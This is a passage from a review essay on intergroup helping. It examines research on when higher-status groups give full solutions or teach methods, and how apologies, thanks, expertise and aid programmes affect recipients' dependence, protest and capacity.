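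In the fourth experiment, participants watched a video of a wealthy or poor female student asking for help with math. She asked either for an explanation of the principles or for someone to solve many similar questions and show her the answers. Among students who asked for the principles, participants found the poor student more impressive and more motivated than the wealthy one. Flynn concludes that people who need help should ask for instruction. That is probably good advice, but participants only judged the student, and they might still have given her the answers instead of an explanation.

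None of these participants had a lead to protect, yet the pattern looks the same as the one in Nadler's model, with lower-status people getting answers while methods stay with higher-status people. The effect on recipients may also be the same, since a poor student who is given only answers doesn't learn the method, whether her tutor fears her or underestimates her.

The two explanations predict different behaviour when a lower-status group starts to catch up. People who give answers because they doubt the recipients' ability should switch to hints, since a group that is improving must be more able than they had thought. People who are defending their lead should give more answers. In *Defensive Helping*, Negev pupils who had read a neutral text gave fewer full solutions when the other school was catching up (1.2 against 1.9), as if they had revised their opinion of it, although this difference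 was not significant. Pupils who had read praise of their own school gave many more full solutions when the other school was catching up. The experiment therefore supports defensive helping, but only among people whose attachment to their group has just been strengthened.

People can also hold beliefs about a group's ability in a particular subject. *Gendered Help*, by Chernyak-Hai, Halabi and Nadler, reports two studies in which participants considered a male or female student who needed help with a stereotypically masculine or feminine academic task. In the first, participants said how likely the student was to succeed in future and which kind of help they preferred to offer. In the second, the student had failed for a long time, and participants also judged the student's abilities and the reasons for the failure. Participants were likely to offer dependency-oriented help to a woman who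 failed at a masculine task and to judge her abilities unfavorably. The researchers conclude that helping reproduces status differences between men and women. This would happen even if no man in the study minded women succeeding at the task, because the stereotype alone is enough to produce dependency-oriented help.

People may also use help to reward some behaviours and discourage others. In *Gender and Intergroup Helping*, Abad-Merino, Dovidio and colleagues (2016) described to participants a man or a woman with practical problems and a history of either prosocial or antisocial behaviour, and asked whether they would accept small tax rises to pay for help. Their answers depended on the combination of the person's sex, the person's history and the kind of help (p = .012). Participants tended to support autonomy-oriented help less for an antisocial man than for a prosocial one, and dependency-oriented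 help more for a prosocial woman than for an antisocial one.

Abad-Merino and colleagues interpret this as social control, in which a woman who behaves as others think she should gets looked after and a man who misbehaves loses his chance to become independent. Beliefs about ability don't obviously explain why a woman's good behaviour should get her more looking after. The idea is interesting but needs better evidence. Neither of the two specific comparisons reached significance (p = .074 and p = .072), each rested on only about 40 people, and the three-way interaction accounts for about 4% of the variation.

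Managers are a useful comparison because they outrank their staff as individuals, often without any difference in social group. *To Give a Fish or to Teach How to Fish*, a study of leaders' help to their employees, collected examples of both kinds of help from 50 American managers. Building an Excel macro for someone without explaining it was dependency-oriented help, while letting the employee control the mouse as the manager explains where to click was autonomy-oriented. The researchers turned such examples into two six-item scales. In a sample of 100 workers, the scales were uncorrelated (−.06), so knowing that a leader gives a lot of one kind of help doesn't help to predict how much they give of the other. Knab and colleagues found a similarly weak link in their two smaller German studies, but in their other three studies, people who supported one kind of help also tended to support the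 other.

In a further sample of 200 workers, people who more often took over their employees' problems also reported more rude or harmful behaviour toward colleagues (correlation .19) and described themselves as more directive (.24), although the directiveness scale was unreliable. They also scored slightly higher on *altruistic calling*, the wish to make a positive difference in employees' lives (.17). Teaching employees correlated more strongly with altruistic calling (.28) and much more strongly with empowering leadership (.67), which is nearly the same thing as teaching. All these measures are self-reports, and the correlations for taking over are small. They are consistent with some bosses taking over because they are domineering and others because they want to be kind.

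### Urgency, cost and kindness

Many people give full solutions because the recipient needs something now. A refugee who arrived last night needs a bed before a language course. In all five studies by Knab and colleagues, average support was higher for full solutions than for tools, by 0.15 to 0.90 points on a 7-point scale. People who felt little threat presumably contributed to that difference, and the simplest explanation is that several of the items about full solutions concerned food, clothes and shelter. Support for tools might be higher than support for full solutions if the questions were about people who had lived in the country for ten years.

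Urgency doesn't explain the school experiments, in which pupils helped a rival with easy problems even though nobody urgently needed the answers. It also can't explain why Jewish participants who favoured hierarchy would choose dependency-oriented help more for Arab students than for Jewish ones, unless they thought Arab students' needs were more urgent. Researchers could test this by telling participants how soon the recipient needs the help and seeing whether the preference remains when there is plenty of time.

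Differences in time and money are harder to dismiss as an explanation. Teaching people to do something usually takes longer than doing it for them, and schooling costs more than a bag of clothes. Knab and colleagues designed most of their questions in pairs, with the same action, such as signing a petition, for both kinds of help, but the help itself may still have differed in cost. That difference could explain their main finding even if participants had no wish to preserve a hierarchy. A person with little enthusiasm for refugees, whose friends expect some gesture, will pick the cheapest one, and a petition for coupons may look cheaper than one for money. The tax questions in the studies of poverty and gender partly address this, because participants could compare programmes that would cost them the same. A better test would make the full solution cost more than the tool and check whether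 threatened people still preferred it, which would mean they were willing to pay more to keep the other group dependent.

Kindness seems the most likely reason for most everyday help, and it explains fairly well how much people help. It explains less well why the kind of help should change when a newspaper or an experimenter says that the status gap is closing, because the recipients need a method as much as before. But kindness can also depend on whom people see as part of their group. Pupils in *Defensive Helping* who had read about their region may have offered hints because they wanted the other school to do well, and Halabi and colleagues' participants may have taken more trouble over Jewish students for the same reason. People often want those close to them to become independent but want strangers merely to be all right. They would then give insiders more tools and outsiders more full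 solutions even without a threat to their status, which is a good reason for experiments to compare secure and insecure status leads as well as insiders and outsiders.

Most of the evidence is about what people say they would do. Cunningham and Platow used scenarios, Halabi and colleagues asked how likely participants were to help, and Ferolino's students approved hypothetical taxes. Knab and colleagues note that intentions often predict behaviour less well than one might hope, but they also cite a recent study in which people behaved more morally than they had predicted. Stated intentions could therefore overstate or understate how much people actually help. This error probably matters more for tools than for full solutions, because a person can donate a coat the same afternoon but has to turn up every week to teach German.

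The school experiments recorded choices, not just opinions, but only about test problems in a single session. *To Give a Fish or to Teach How to Fish* also asked leaders how many times they had given each kind of help in the past two weeks. Those answers concern real employees, though leaders may remember their own behavior too favorably. Knab and colleagues suggest working with volunteers and charities, or adapting economic games so that players can either give money to a disadvantaged group or change the rules that disadvantage it. In such a game, helpers would pay for their choice, and researchers could vary how fast the other group was catching up. The records of a town council or an aid agency would be messier, but they could show whether spending on training falls in the years when the people it trains begin to compete.

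## When full solutions are accepted without resentment

In Nadler's model, some recipients should accept a full solution calmly, because he and Halabi expect resentment mainly from people who identify strongly with their group and think the status gap is closing. Researchers have since studied whether other conditions, such as an apology, an expert helper or a chance to help in return, make full solutions easier to accept.

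Help may still harm recipients who have stopped objecting to it. The poorer town could grow fond of the visiting engineers and remain unable to repair its pump. A full solution can imply that recipients are incompetent, and it can leave them relying on a helper who may one day stop coming. A condition that prevents either effect removes a harm. A condition that only stops recipients from minding achieves less, though it is still worth something, since resentment is unpleasant and a town that sends the engineers away has no water.

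### People who think the order is fair

Chernyak-Hai and colleagues found that Arab participants who saw the social hierarchy as both just and stable had a significantly stronger preference for dependency-oriented help from Jews. Participants who scored low on system justification were generally unwilling to ask a Jewish helper for help. They were somewhat willing to ask for autonomy-oriented help, but only when the hierarchy looked stable.

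The low scorers are more informative because some were in the unfair but permanent case, where Nadler's argument suggests that people might take full solutions and resent them. Instead, they leaned toward tools and didn't want much help of any kind. Their answers also fit the 2002 version of the model better than the 2006 version. If they had objected only to full solutions, they should have been at least as willing to ask for tools when the hierarchy looked open to change as when it looked permanent.

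High scorers may differ from low scorers in other ways that make asking easier, such as having more Jewish friends.

Even if the belief itself makes people willing to accept full solutions, it may not do them much good. Jost and Hunyady (2005), in *Antecedents and Consequences of System-Justifying Ideologies*, describe a motive to defend the status quo, which seems to soothe people who act on it. But among disadvantaged groups it also goes with lower self-esteem, lower well-being and less favouritism toward their own group, while among advantaged groups it goes with higher levels of all three. A resident who believes that his poorer town deserves its rank may not feel insulted by the repair crew because he already shares the low opinion of his town that the help implies.

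This is probably too bleak for some recipients. Rubin, Owuamalam and colleagues (2023) argue in *A social identity model of system attitudes (SIMSA)* that social identity theory can explain why disadvantaged people defend the system, without assuming a separate motive to do so. Residents who call the system fair because they expect their town to rise within it have not accepted an inferior place. For them, a free repair may just be a way to keep the water running in the meantime. The system may also be fair. If the richer town did earn its lead, admitting it is not demeaning, although the poorer town still depends on the engineers.

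### After an apology

In *When intergroup apology is not enough*, Halabi reports two experiments in which an Israeli official apologised either formally, as one group to another, or interpersonally. In the first, when status relations looked unstable, Arab students who had received the formal apology sought less dependency-oriented help and more autonomy-oriented help from a Jewish study coordinator than those who had received the interpersonal one. In the second, Ethiopian Jewish newcomers read about an Ethiopian student who received an unrequested full solution from a Jewish Israeli student. When status relations looked unstable, they too reacted more negatively after the formal apology than after the interpersonal one.

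Halabi suggests that lower-status groups question a higher-status group's motives for apologising, especially when the ranking is insecure. Shnabel, Halabi and SimanTov-Nachlieli (2015) also link unstable relations to apologies that seem insincere. Alternatively, a formal apology may remind everyone which group they belong to, and Nadler thinks this reminder turns help between two people into help between groups. In either case, comparing two apologies can't show that the better one improves on no apology.

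Apologies may work better when the wronged group keeps some control. In *Allowing the victim to draw a line in history*, students received an apology for derogatory remarks by a rival university. Those who were free to accept or reject it found it more empathic, which in turn increased forgiveness. The experiment was about forgiveness, not help, but a helper could easily offer the same freedom by making clear that refusing will not cause offence.

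An apology doesn't teach the poorer town to repair its own pumps, but it can turn help into compensation. Suppose the richer town admits that it took most of the water budget for years and pays for pump repairs to make up for it. The poorer town then owes nothing for the repairs. Mauss's chief stood below the giver because he was in debt, but someone who collects a debt doesn't stand below the person who pays it. This removes a real harm, but only because the richer town has admitted the debt and is paying it. An apology without admission or payment probably removes the complaint at most. If the formal apology led Arab students to ask for tools, it may have served them better than an apology that made full solutions easier to accept.

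### Rivals, secrets and experts

In their study of requests for another group's help, Van Leeuwen, Täuber and Sassenberg (2011) distinguish conflicts over a task from conflicts over a relationship. Two departments can disagree about which software to buy without either thinking less of the other, and if one accepts the other's finished solution, that settles a practical matter. But if they are arguing about who should defer to whom, the department that accepts the solution concedes that it should defer.

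Van Leeuwen and Täuber cite research in which people reacted angrily to a competitor's offer of help and liked the competitor less. They think cooperative goals make help legitimate, because an offer can then mean that the helper wants both sides to succeed. A common goal removes some of the harm if recipients share in the success, but it doesn't ensure that they can do the work themselves when the project ends.

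Secret help shows more clearly that a group can depend on outsiders without resenting it. Van Leeuwen and Täuber describe two of their own earlier studies in which members of higher-status groups avoided asking for help they needed if the lower-status group could see them ask. When they could get the help in private, effectively by spying, they sought more of it than lower-status groups did. The second study found this only when the status difference was illegitimate and therefore open to change. These groups relied on the outsiders just as much in secret, so they had been avoiding the appearance of dependence.

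The helper's expertise might also matter, and Alvarez and van Leeuwen (2011) compared help from experts with help from peers. Answers from an expert should hurt less, because a pupil who needs the answer from a classmate learns something about where she stands in the class, while someone who needs an accountant is like most other people. Expertise can also let lower-status groups help higher-status ones. Van Leeuwen and Täuber give the example of an administrative department that ranks below research and development but can still legitimately offer it help with administration.

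When nobody expects recipients to have a skill themselves, a full solution from an expert doesn't insult them, so their lack of complaint isn't just silence about an insult. Recipients may find it harder to believe that no insult is implied when one group supplies all the experts, since people in a region that has never produced a surgeon may start to wonder why.

Expectations also matter when no group is involved. Sierksma and Brummelman (2025), in *Here, let me do it for you*, gave 619 children aged 7 to 9 in the Netherlands the correct answer, a hint or no help. Across three preregistered experiments, children who received help felt less competent and liked the task less. Children that age are expected to be learning to do such tasks, so help may suggest that they are failing. Adults who hire an accountant aren't being tested on their accounting, so the help need not suggest failure.

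### Helping in return

Nadler expects lower-status groups to accept full solutions more readily if they can repay them. Van Leeuwen and Täuber studied the repaying side, asking what lower-status groups gain from helping higher-status ones. Students at VU University Amsterdam joined three-person teams that supposedly competed with a team from the University of Amsterdam at Trivial Pursuit. The experimenters told some students that their team had lost by 31 correct answers to 22, and others that it had won by the same score. In the next round, the two teams also had a common goal, because the experimenters would compare their joint score with those of teams from other cities. Each student had 16 chances to send the other team an answer. Half of the students received requests for answers, and the rest could offer answers without being asked.

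| Student's own team | Answers sent on request (of 16) | Answers offered without a request (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Had lost | 11.2 | 8.9 |
| Had won | 12.4 | 7.6 |

Van Leeuwen and Täuber argue that social norms discourage lower-status people from offering unrequested help to higher-status people, since it looks presumptuous. The averages give this little support. Members of losing teams offered slightly more unrequested answers than members of winning teams, and the winners' helping dropped more when nobody had requested help. They base the argument instead on the link between knowledge and requested help in the losing teams.

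A second experiment, with 75 students, tested whether the losing teams were showing what they knew. Every student received ten requests. Some could send their own answers, and others could send correct answers supplied by the experimenter. The other team knew where the answers came from. The supplied answers were more useful, and students sent more of them (9.2 against 7.1). But knowledge predicted helping only among students from losing teams who sent their own answers. These students also felt closer to their team than winners did, and were more eager to make a good impression on its behalf.

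This suggests that they were promoting the team rather than setting themselves apart from it. The evidence is thin, because the key interaction has a p-value of about .044 and there were only about 19 students per condition. Still, the idea fits work by Hopkins and colleagues, which van Leeuwen and Täuber cite. In that work, Scots who faced the English stereotype that they are stingy became more generous to the Welsh.

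These students expected the other team to help them after a break, so they had an obvious reason to earn a favour. But their hope for help in return did not vary with status or the source of the answers. The experimenters ended the session before the teams swapped roles, so they could not test whether students who had given answers felt more comfortable receiving them, which must be true if the idea of repayment is right.

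Helping in return removes a harm if the other side needs what it gets back, since the debt is then settled and the original helper has a reason to keep coming. A token return, as when a charity invents little jobs so that its clients will feel useful, stops the complaint but leaves the harm. In these experiments, a computer made up all the requests, and students from losing teams still took the chance to show what they knew. A higher-status group could flatter a lower-status one in the same way without relying on it.

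### The same answer for everyone

Giving someone only the answer implies less about their ability if helpers do the same for everyone. Urschler (2016), in *To help, or not to help, that is not the only question*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Regensburg, reports three online studies of whether the recipient's status affects the kind of help people give in different countries. Participants guided a supposed 30-year-old man from their own country, who got stuck on two puzzles and asked for help. They saw the solution and an explanation of how to reach it, and chose which to send him. In two studies, the man was either a doctor or in a lower-status job. In the third, he had an IQ of either 120 or 80, and all participants were told that their own was 100.

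The table shows how many of those who helped sent the explanation. Urschler reports odds rather than counts, but these counts match his odds and nearly reproduce his statistical tests.

| Man who asked for help | Country | Higher status | Lower status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor or craftsman | Germany | 12 of 14 | 3 of 12 |
| Doctor or craftsman | Turkey | 10 of 19 | 7 of 12 |
| Doctor or kitchen hand | United States | 14 of 19 | 9 of 26 |
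| Doctor or kitchen hand | India | 12 of 17 | 6 of 16 |
| IQ of 120 or 80 | Germany | 25 of 34 | 7 of 27 |
| IQ of 120 or 80 | Turkey | 18 of 31 | 12 of 26 |

Germans mostly explained the puzzles to the higher-status man and gave the lower-status man answers, while Turks treated the two men much the same. The difference between the two countries was significant both times. Urschler reports p-values of .009 and .019, but the test statistics imply about .014 and .043. Status changed the share who sent an explanation by 39 percentage points among Americans and 33 among Indians. Urschler concludes that status mattered less in India than in the United States, but that difference was far from significant (p = .622).

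Urschler attributes the pattern to individualism, arguing that people in individualistic countries pay more attention to a person's own status. On the scale he mainly relies on, the United States scores 91, Germany 67, India 48 and Turkey 37, so Americans should have made the sharpest distinction, but Germans did. His other measure, a survey score for how much people value autonomy, fits better, with Germany highest, the United States and India tied, and Turkey lowest. With only four countries, that fit could easily be luck, and the countries differ in many other ways.

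These were choices by givers, so they don't show that Turkish recipients mind answers less, but they do suggest why recipients there might. In the IQ study, 20 of the 29 Germans who sent a bare answer sent it to the man with the low IQ, compared with 14 of 27 Turks. A German who gets only the answer therefore has some reason to suspect that the helper thinks little of him, while a Turk has almost none. If so, the insult is missing in Turkey. The other harm is the same in both countries, because a man who has only the answer is no better prepared for the next puzzle.

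### When people specialise and trade

At best, the conditions discussed so far make dependence mutual. Another argument is that depending on other people's finished work is nothing to be ashamed of, and that insisting on tools can be a mistake.

Suppose both towns need one pump repair and one cleared mountain road each winter, and their crews take different amounts of time.

| | Pump repair | Clearing a road |
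|---|---|---|
| Richer town | 10 hours | 12 hours |
| Poorer town | 30 hours | 15 hours |

If each town does its own work, the richer one spends 22 hours and the poorer one 45. If the richer town's engineers repair both pumps and the poorer town clears both roads, the richer town spends 20 hours and the poorer one 30. Both save time, even though the richer town is faster at both jobs. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. The poorer town gives up less by clearing roads than by repairing pumps, so it should clear roads and get its repairs from the engineers.

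Each of those repairs is a full solution, and the residents may never learn how the pump works. Yet it would be odd to call their dependence humiliating. They pay for the repairs, the engineers rely on them too, and they can complain about bad work without seeming ungrateful. Almost everyone depends on others in this way. People who accepted only tools would have to bake their own bread and set their own broken bones, which would leave them much poorer and with little more dignity. On this view, self-respect depends on having something to offer and some say over the terms, and it matters little whether the help is a solution or a tool.

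I think this argument is right, but it is weaker when one town depends on the deal more than the other, as happens here. If the deal collapses, the richer town loses 2 hours a winter and the poorer town loses 15. The richer town can therefore threaten to leave much more credibly, and could demand several extra hours of road clearing in return for staying. Even when both towns benefit, one that is easy to replace may have to be as deferential as one that lives on charity.

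Trade also improves the poorer town's income more than its status. If both towns admire engineers more than road crews, the poorer town's residents may still feel inferior even though trade saves the town 15 hours. Those savings also don't address the grievance of residents who clear roads because they never had the chance to study engineering.

Much therefore depends on whether the poorer town has an alternative. If its council could train mechanics within a year or hire a firm from elsewhere, but calls the engineers because that is cheaper, the full solution is an ordinary purchase. If the town has no other way to get water, the residents may be just as polite to the engineers, but they have to be because they depend on them.

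## What each kind of help does to the gap afterwards

A town that accepts repairs because it has no other way to get water will stay dependent for now. It is less clear that the repairs secure the richer town's lead, although researchers often write as if they do. Knab and colleagues describe dependency-oriented help as help "that preserves the power hierarchy", and Hanioti and colleagues write that it maintains the existing differences between helpers and recipients. But both teams studied the people who give the help, not what happened to the recipients afterwards.

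Help might strengthen a group's lead by changing what observers think, what recipients demand or what recipients can do, and these don't have to change together. Suppose the engineers finally run their course, and the poorer town's mechanics learn to maintain the pump. A regional newspaper might praise the richer town for its know-how, and grateful residents of the poorer town might drop their complaint about the water budget. The poorer town would then be more capable, but people in the region would rank it lower and its residents would press less for equality.

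### What observers conclude

*The Impact of Intergroup Helping on Third Parties' Perceptions of Group Reputation* (Täuber and van Leeuwen, 2017) reports two experiments, with 116 and 78 participants, on how outsiders judge groups that offer or request help. Observers believed the group offering help had higher status. In the second experiment, they also considered that group more attractive and gave it more resources. The researchers conclude that the new status difference quickly solidified.

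If outsiders behave this way in real life, helping could reinforce a group's lead, because the group that helps looks competent and receives more resources, which let it help again. The result also helps explain van Leeuwen and Täuber's earlier finding that higher-status groups avoid asking for help when the other group can see them ask. These groups may be right to expect that a visible request will lower their standing.

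The experiments show how help can create a ranking, whereas Nadler claims that help preserves an existing one. They also can't show how long the effect lasts, since observers who favour a group soon after learning about it may have forgotten it a month later. Because the researchers compared offering help with requesting it, the difference could come from admiration for the helpers, a lower opinion of those who ask, or both.

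The main limitation for Nadler's distinction is that Täuber and van Leeuwen did not compare full solutions with tools. Observers might admire a group that offers lessons at least as much as one that offers answers. The experiments found that looking competent mattered more for a group's reputation than looking warm, and teaching is a good way to look competent. Shi and colleagues' Chinese readers thought Country X more competent when it mainly shared know-how. Those readers belonged to the group receiving the help, so outsiders might judge differently. But if outsiders agree with them, a higher-status group could gain more prestige by giving tools, even while it lost part of its lead in skill.

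### Whether recipients still press for equality

A higher-status group can keep its lead more easily if the lower-status group stops challenging it. Ksenofontov and Becker (2019), in *The Harmful Side of Thanks*, tested whether lower-status people protest less after they thank a powerful person for help. In each of their five studies, with 825 people in total, the powerful person first did something unfair and then did the participant a favour. This resembles the case where the richer town takes most of the water budget and then repairs the poorer town's pump.

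In the first study, participants played employees in a computer task run by a manager. He gave himself all the easy problems, so the employees failed and missed their chance to win lottery tickets. He then offered to give the participant more easy problems in the next round. Some participants had to reply with one of three messages of thanks, and the others with a neutral message such as "I have read the message". All participants then said how willing they would be to protest on behalf of the employees.

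In the next two studies, students imagined a professor who marked a presentation down because of changes he had recommended. He denied recommending them but raised the grade slightly. The students chose whether to thank him. In the fourth study, American women imagined a male colleague who reported on a joint project to the boss without them because, he said, such things go better "between guys". He added that he had put in a good word for them. The experimenters assigned some women to thank him and others just to say goodbye.

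The last study recorded actual behaviour. Female psychology students in Germany thought they were working online with two other students. One of them, a man, proposed a quota for male research assistants on the grounds that men had won all the Nobel prizes. Later he gave his course credits to "the ladies". Two-thirds could reply to him and the rest could not. The participants then had seven ways to protest, such as vetoing his application for a job as a research assistant or writing a complaint about him.

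| Study | People | Who decided on thanks | Protest after thanks | Protest without thanks | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair manager | 95 | Experimenters | 3.89 | 4.35 | .045 |
| Professor, first version | 125 | Participants | 3.78 | 4.22 | .043 |
| Professor, second version | 264 | Participants | 3.62 | 4.03 | .017 |
| Sexist colleague | 248 | Experimenters | 4.20 | 4.24 | .763 |
| Male student, actual protest (0 to 1) | 93 | Participants who could reply | 0.09 | 0.27 | <.001 |

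In the last study, participants who thanked the man used about 0.6 of the seven forms of protest on average, while the others used about 1.9. A week later, the difference was smaller but still significant (0.10 against 0.23).

In three of the five studies, however, participants decided whether to say thank you. A student who thinks the professor behaved reasonably is more likely to thank him and has less reason to complain. The manager and colleague studies avoid this problem because the experimenters chose who gave thanks. The difference in protest barely reached significance in the manager study and was almost zero in the colleague study. Averaging the two, with more weight on the larger study, gives a reduction in protest of about 0.14 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

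Ksenofontov and Becker suggest that the colleague's behaviour was too unfair for thanks to make a difference. About 70% of the women gave it the lowest possible fairness rating. Thanks did reduce protest significantly among women who rated the behaviour above 4.46 out of 7 for fairness, but only 4.5% of the women, about 11 people, rated it that highly. The researchers looked for this pattern after their main prediction failed, so it justifies little more than running another study.

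In the male student study, the experimenters randomly decided which women could reply, which helps test whether saying thanks changed behaviour. If the women who gave thanks were simply the sort who don't protest, then those who could reply but chose not to thank should have protested more than those who couldn't reply, since the second group would still include women of that sort. The two groups protested about equally, which supports the idea that saying thanks changed behaviour. But they had only 26 and 32 people, so the study could easily have missed a difference of the expected size. The cleanest comparison is between everyone who could reply and everyone who couldn't. Based on the published figures, their protest averaged about 0.17 and 0.27 respectively, with a p-value of roughly .08.

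Ksenofontov and Becker think thanks might discourage protest because people who say it are also forgiving the wrong. Women whom the experimenters told to thank the colleague did forgive him more (2.77 against 2.34 out of 7), and women who forgave him more protested less. However, the link between forgiveness and protest is only a correlation, and the women who thanked him protested as much as the others.

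Morinaga, Ideguchi and colleagues (2021), in *The harmful side of expressing thanks*, re-examined the professor study with students in Japan and added a second scenario about a boss. They found no significant effect of thanks on protest or forgiveness in either scenario. Students who thanked the professor were slightly less willing to protest than those who just said goodbye (4.49 against 4.70 out of 7), while those who thanked the boss were slightly more willing (3.41 against 3.00).

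This is weak evidence against the original result because the samples were small. The main analysis of the professor scenario used only the 26 of 76 students who correctly remembered that he had raised the grade. The boss scenario had 45. If thanks reduced protest by about 0.4 standard deviations, as in the German professor studies, the study would have had roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting it with the professor and a one-in-four chance with the boss. Including the students who failed the memory check gave almost the same results. The study also wasn't an exact repeat, because the researchers told students whether to thank the professor, while the German students chose for themselves.

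The failed memory checks may mean that many readers did not see the professor's act as a favour. In the story, the students expected the top grade and ended up with a lower one, even after he had raised it. If so, thanking him would have been mere politeness. Morinaga and colleagues offer two other explanations. Japanese students often thank superiors with an apology, *sumimasen*, so the study's *arigatō gozaimasu* may have felt unnatural. Or the favour may have produced forgiveness whether or not anyone said thanks.

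The second explanation shows what is missing from both papers. Everyone received a favour, so the papers can show whether thanking someone for help reduces protest, but not whether the help itself does. The favours were easier problems, a better grade, a good word and course credits, which gave people something they wanted without making them better able to get it themselves. It would be useful to know whether residents who had learned to repair the pump also stopped asking about the water budget. They might be even more grateful, or bolder because they no longer needed the engineers.

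Giving thanks may weaken a group's will to protest, but withholding it can lose the group goodwill. Ksenofontov and Becker cite a German minister who called refugees ungrateful for leaving shelters with unbearable conditions, and research in which insecure people in power thought worse of subordinates who hadn't thanked them. They don't recommend that disadvantaged people stop thanking others, but suggest paying attention to the kind of help and to who holds the power. That is sensible even if the effect on protest turns out to be small.

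### How people who were helped go on to help others

Recipients can also try to recover their standing by becoming helpers. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Status Threat or Grateful Reciprocity?*, surveyed 252 full-time employees in China. In the first survey, participants reported how much their colleagues helped them with work tasks, whether they felt their standing in the team was under threat, and how competitive their workplace was. A week later, they reported how much they had given colleagues solutions without explaining them, and how much they had taught colleagues to solve problems themselves.

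People who had received more help gave more of both kinds, but the link was much stronger for teaching. The coefficient relating help received to help given was 0.390 for teaching and 0.154 for direct solutions.

Wu and colleagues then estimated how much of each link feeling threatened explained. People who received more help felt slightly more threatened, and people who felt threatened gave more direct solutions and, with help received held constant, taught a little less. Threat accounted for about half of the small link between receiving help and giving direct solutions, but offset only about 7% of the positive link with teaching. Nadler would expect threatened people to prefer direct solutions, but most of these employees didn't feel very threatened (the average was 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7).

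Receiving help was more strongly linked to threat in competitive workplaces, and the link was not significant in the least competitive ones. This fits the idea that help hurts when people compete for rank. It also suggests that the same help can leave colleagues on good terms in one office and lead them to compete quietly in another.

The survey is weak evidence about cause. It measured help received and threat at the same time, so people who already felt insecure may have asked for more help or noticed it more. All the answers were self-reported, and few people will admit to keeping their colleagues dependent. People in friendly offices probably help each other more in every direction, which would explain much of the link between receiving help and teaching. Wu and colleagues did not measure gratitude, and acknowledge that they can't distinguish it from a habit of returning favours or an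 interest in learning.

They also didn't ask what kind of help people had received, although this probably matters a great deal. Someone who has learned a method can teach it to others, but someone given only the answer has no method to teach. If so, people would tend to pass on the kind of help they had received, and one engineer's course could eventually reach people the engineer had never met. The researchers could test this by adding a few questions to the first survey.

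### What recipients can do when the help ends

Development economists have better evidence on capacity, because they have given aid to people chosen at random and compared them with similar people who got none. Their programmes rarely match Nadler's two kinds of help exactly, so it is more useful to look at what people received than at whether the organisers promised to teach them to support themselves.

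Blattman, Fiala and Martinez (2020), in *The Long Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty*, followed young people in Uganda for nine years. In 2008 a government programme gave thousands of them about $400 each to start skilled trades. Blattman and colleagues report that after four years the grants had raised the amount people worked by 17% and their earnings by 38%. After nine years, people who had received grants worked, earned and consumed about as much as people who hadn't.

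*A multifaceted program causes lasting progress for the very poor* (Banerjee, Duflo, Karlan and co-workers, 2015) reports trials in six countries of what aid workers call the graduation approach. Very poor households received a productive asset such as livestock, along with training, regular coaching, support with daily consumption, encouragement to save, and health education or services. More than 20,000 people enrolled, and the World Economic Forum (2015) summarised the gains over three years as 5% in income per head, 8% in food consumption and 15% in assets. Most of the extra consumption came from self-employment, and according to Banerjee and colleagues the gains lasted at least a year after the programme ended.

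| | Youth grants in Uganda | Graduation programme |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | About $400 in cash to start a trade | An asset, consumption support, training, coaching, encouragement to save and health education or services |
| Who received it | Young people who wanted to start trades | Very poor households |
| Latest results | Nine years after the grants | Three years after the start |
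| Income | Earnings up 38% after four years, no difference after nine | Income per head up 5% |
| Consumption | No difference after nine years | Food consumption up 8% |
| Assets | Still more durable assets after nine years | Up 15% |
| Work | Still more likely to work in a skilled trade | More income from self-employment |

These results are hard to compare because ambitious young people and the poorest households in a village start from very different positions, and because earnings per person and income per household member are different measures. The percentages therefore don't show that cash works better than coaching. The dates don't show that the effects of coaching last longer, either, since the gains in Uganda still looked large after four years.

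In Uganda, the people with grants stopped increasing their investment, and the others caught up through small businesses and casual work. The people with grants did not fall back into their old position, so the result should not be read as a failure of capacity. The World Bank's *Uganda* (2019), a brief for policymakers, counts it as further evidence that cash transfers do little for earnings in the long run. That is fair about earnings, but nine years later the people with grants still had more durable assets and were still more likely to work in a skilled trade. They had kept at least part of what the money helped them acquire, although they no longer earned more than the others.

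The young people in the comparison group, who got no grant, eventually earned just as much as those who did. Many of them had probably been capable all along but short of money, so the grant helped recipients reach sooner what they would have reached anyway. Blattman and colleagues call it a kick-start rather than a lift out of poverty. Several years of higher earnings are valuable, but a donor could not fairly claim to have made the recipients independent, because the others managed that without a grant.

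The graduation trials show that very poor households can earn more after intensive help, but not which part of the help raised their earnings. In Nadler's terms, training and coaching are tools, while food or money for daily needs is closer to a full solution. The gains may come from combining the two. A family that receives a cow but has nothing to eat will be tempted to sell it, and help with food lets them keep the cow until it brings in income. Hanioti and colleagues similarly write that, in helping refugees, meeting immediate needs and campaigning for rights complement each other and matter equally. If this is right, a higher-status group that refuses to give food for fear of creating dependence could build less capacity than one that gives both food and training.

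Neither project tested a full solution alone. Such a test would give some households food for two years, others training at the same cost and others both, then stop all the help on the same day. The trials therefore support one half of Nadler's claim, that assets and training can leave people better off, but not the other half, that full solutions leave people where they were. Food might keep children healthy enough to learn, for example, which would also build capacity, though more slowly.

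The trials also provide little evidence about rank. In Uganda, the giver was the recipients' own government, so the help went from a state to its citizens more than from one group to another. No one asked recipients whether they felt inferior to the donors, or asked outsiders which side they respected more. A gain in capacity can also be far too small to threaten the richer group's lead. If a family in a richer group earns 1,000 a month and a poorer family earns 100, a 5% rise for the poorer family narrows the gap from 900 to 895. If the richer family's income also rises by 1%, the gap widens to 905. The poorer family is better off and may be more independent, but nobody comparing the two groups would notice.

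### Following both kinds of help for years

No study seems to have followed the same two groups for years, compared full solutions with tools, and measured reputation, protest and capacity together. The evidence comes from different people in different settings, mostly from single sessions, studies lasting a week or scenarios about an imaginary professor. Full solutions may secure the higher-status group's lead, as Nadler expects, but nobody has shown that they do.

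To run such a study, a regional water agency could offer one set of villages free repairs by crews from a richer town, another set a maintenance course taught by the same crews, and a third set both, while spending the same amount on each village. Every village would keep an emergency number so that no one was left without water for the sake of the experiment. After three years, the crews would stop coming. Researchers could then count the emergency calls, measure how long each pump stayed broken, and record how often villagers petitioned for a larger share of the water budget. They could also ask people in other parts of the region how they ranked each village relative to the town.

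Villages with trained mechanics might make fewer emergency calls but also fewer complaints, either because residents were grateful or because they had little left to complain about. Researchers couldn't tell contentment from resignation by counting petitions, so they would need to ask residents why they had stopped complaining. They should also ask whether residents believed the richer town's lead would last, because Nadler expects recipients to resent repairs mainly when they think it won't.

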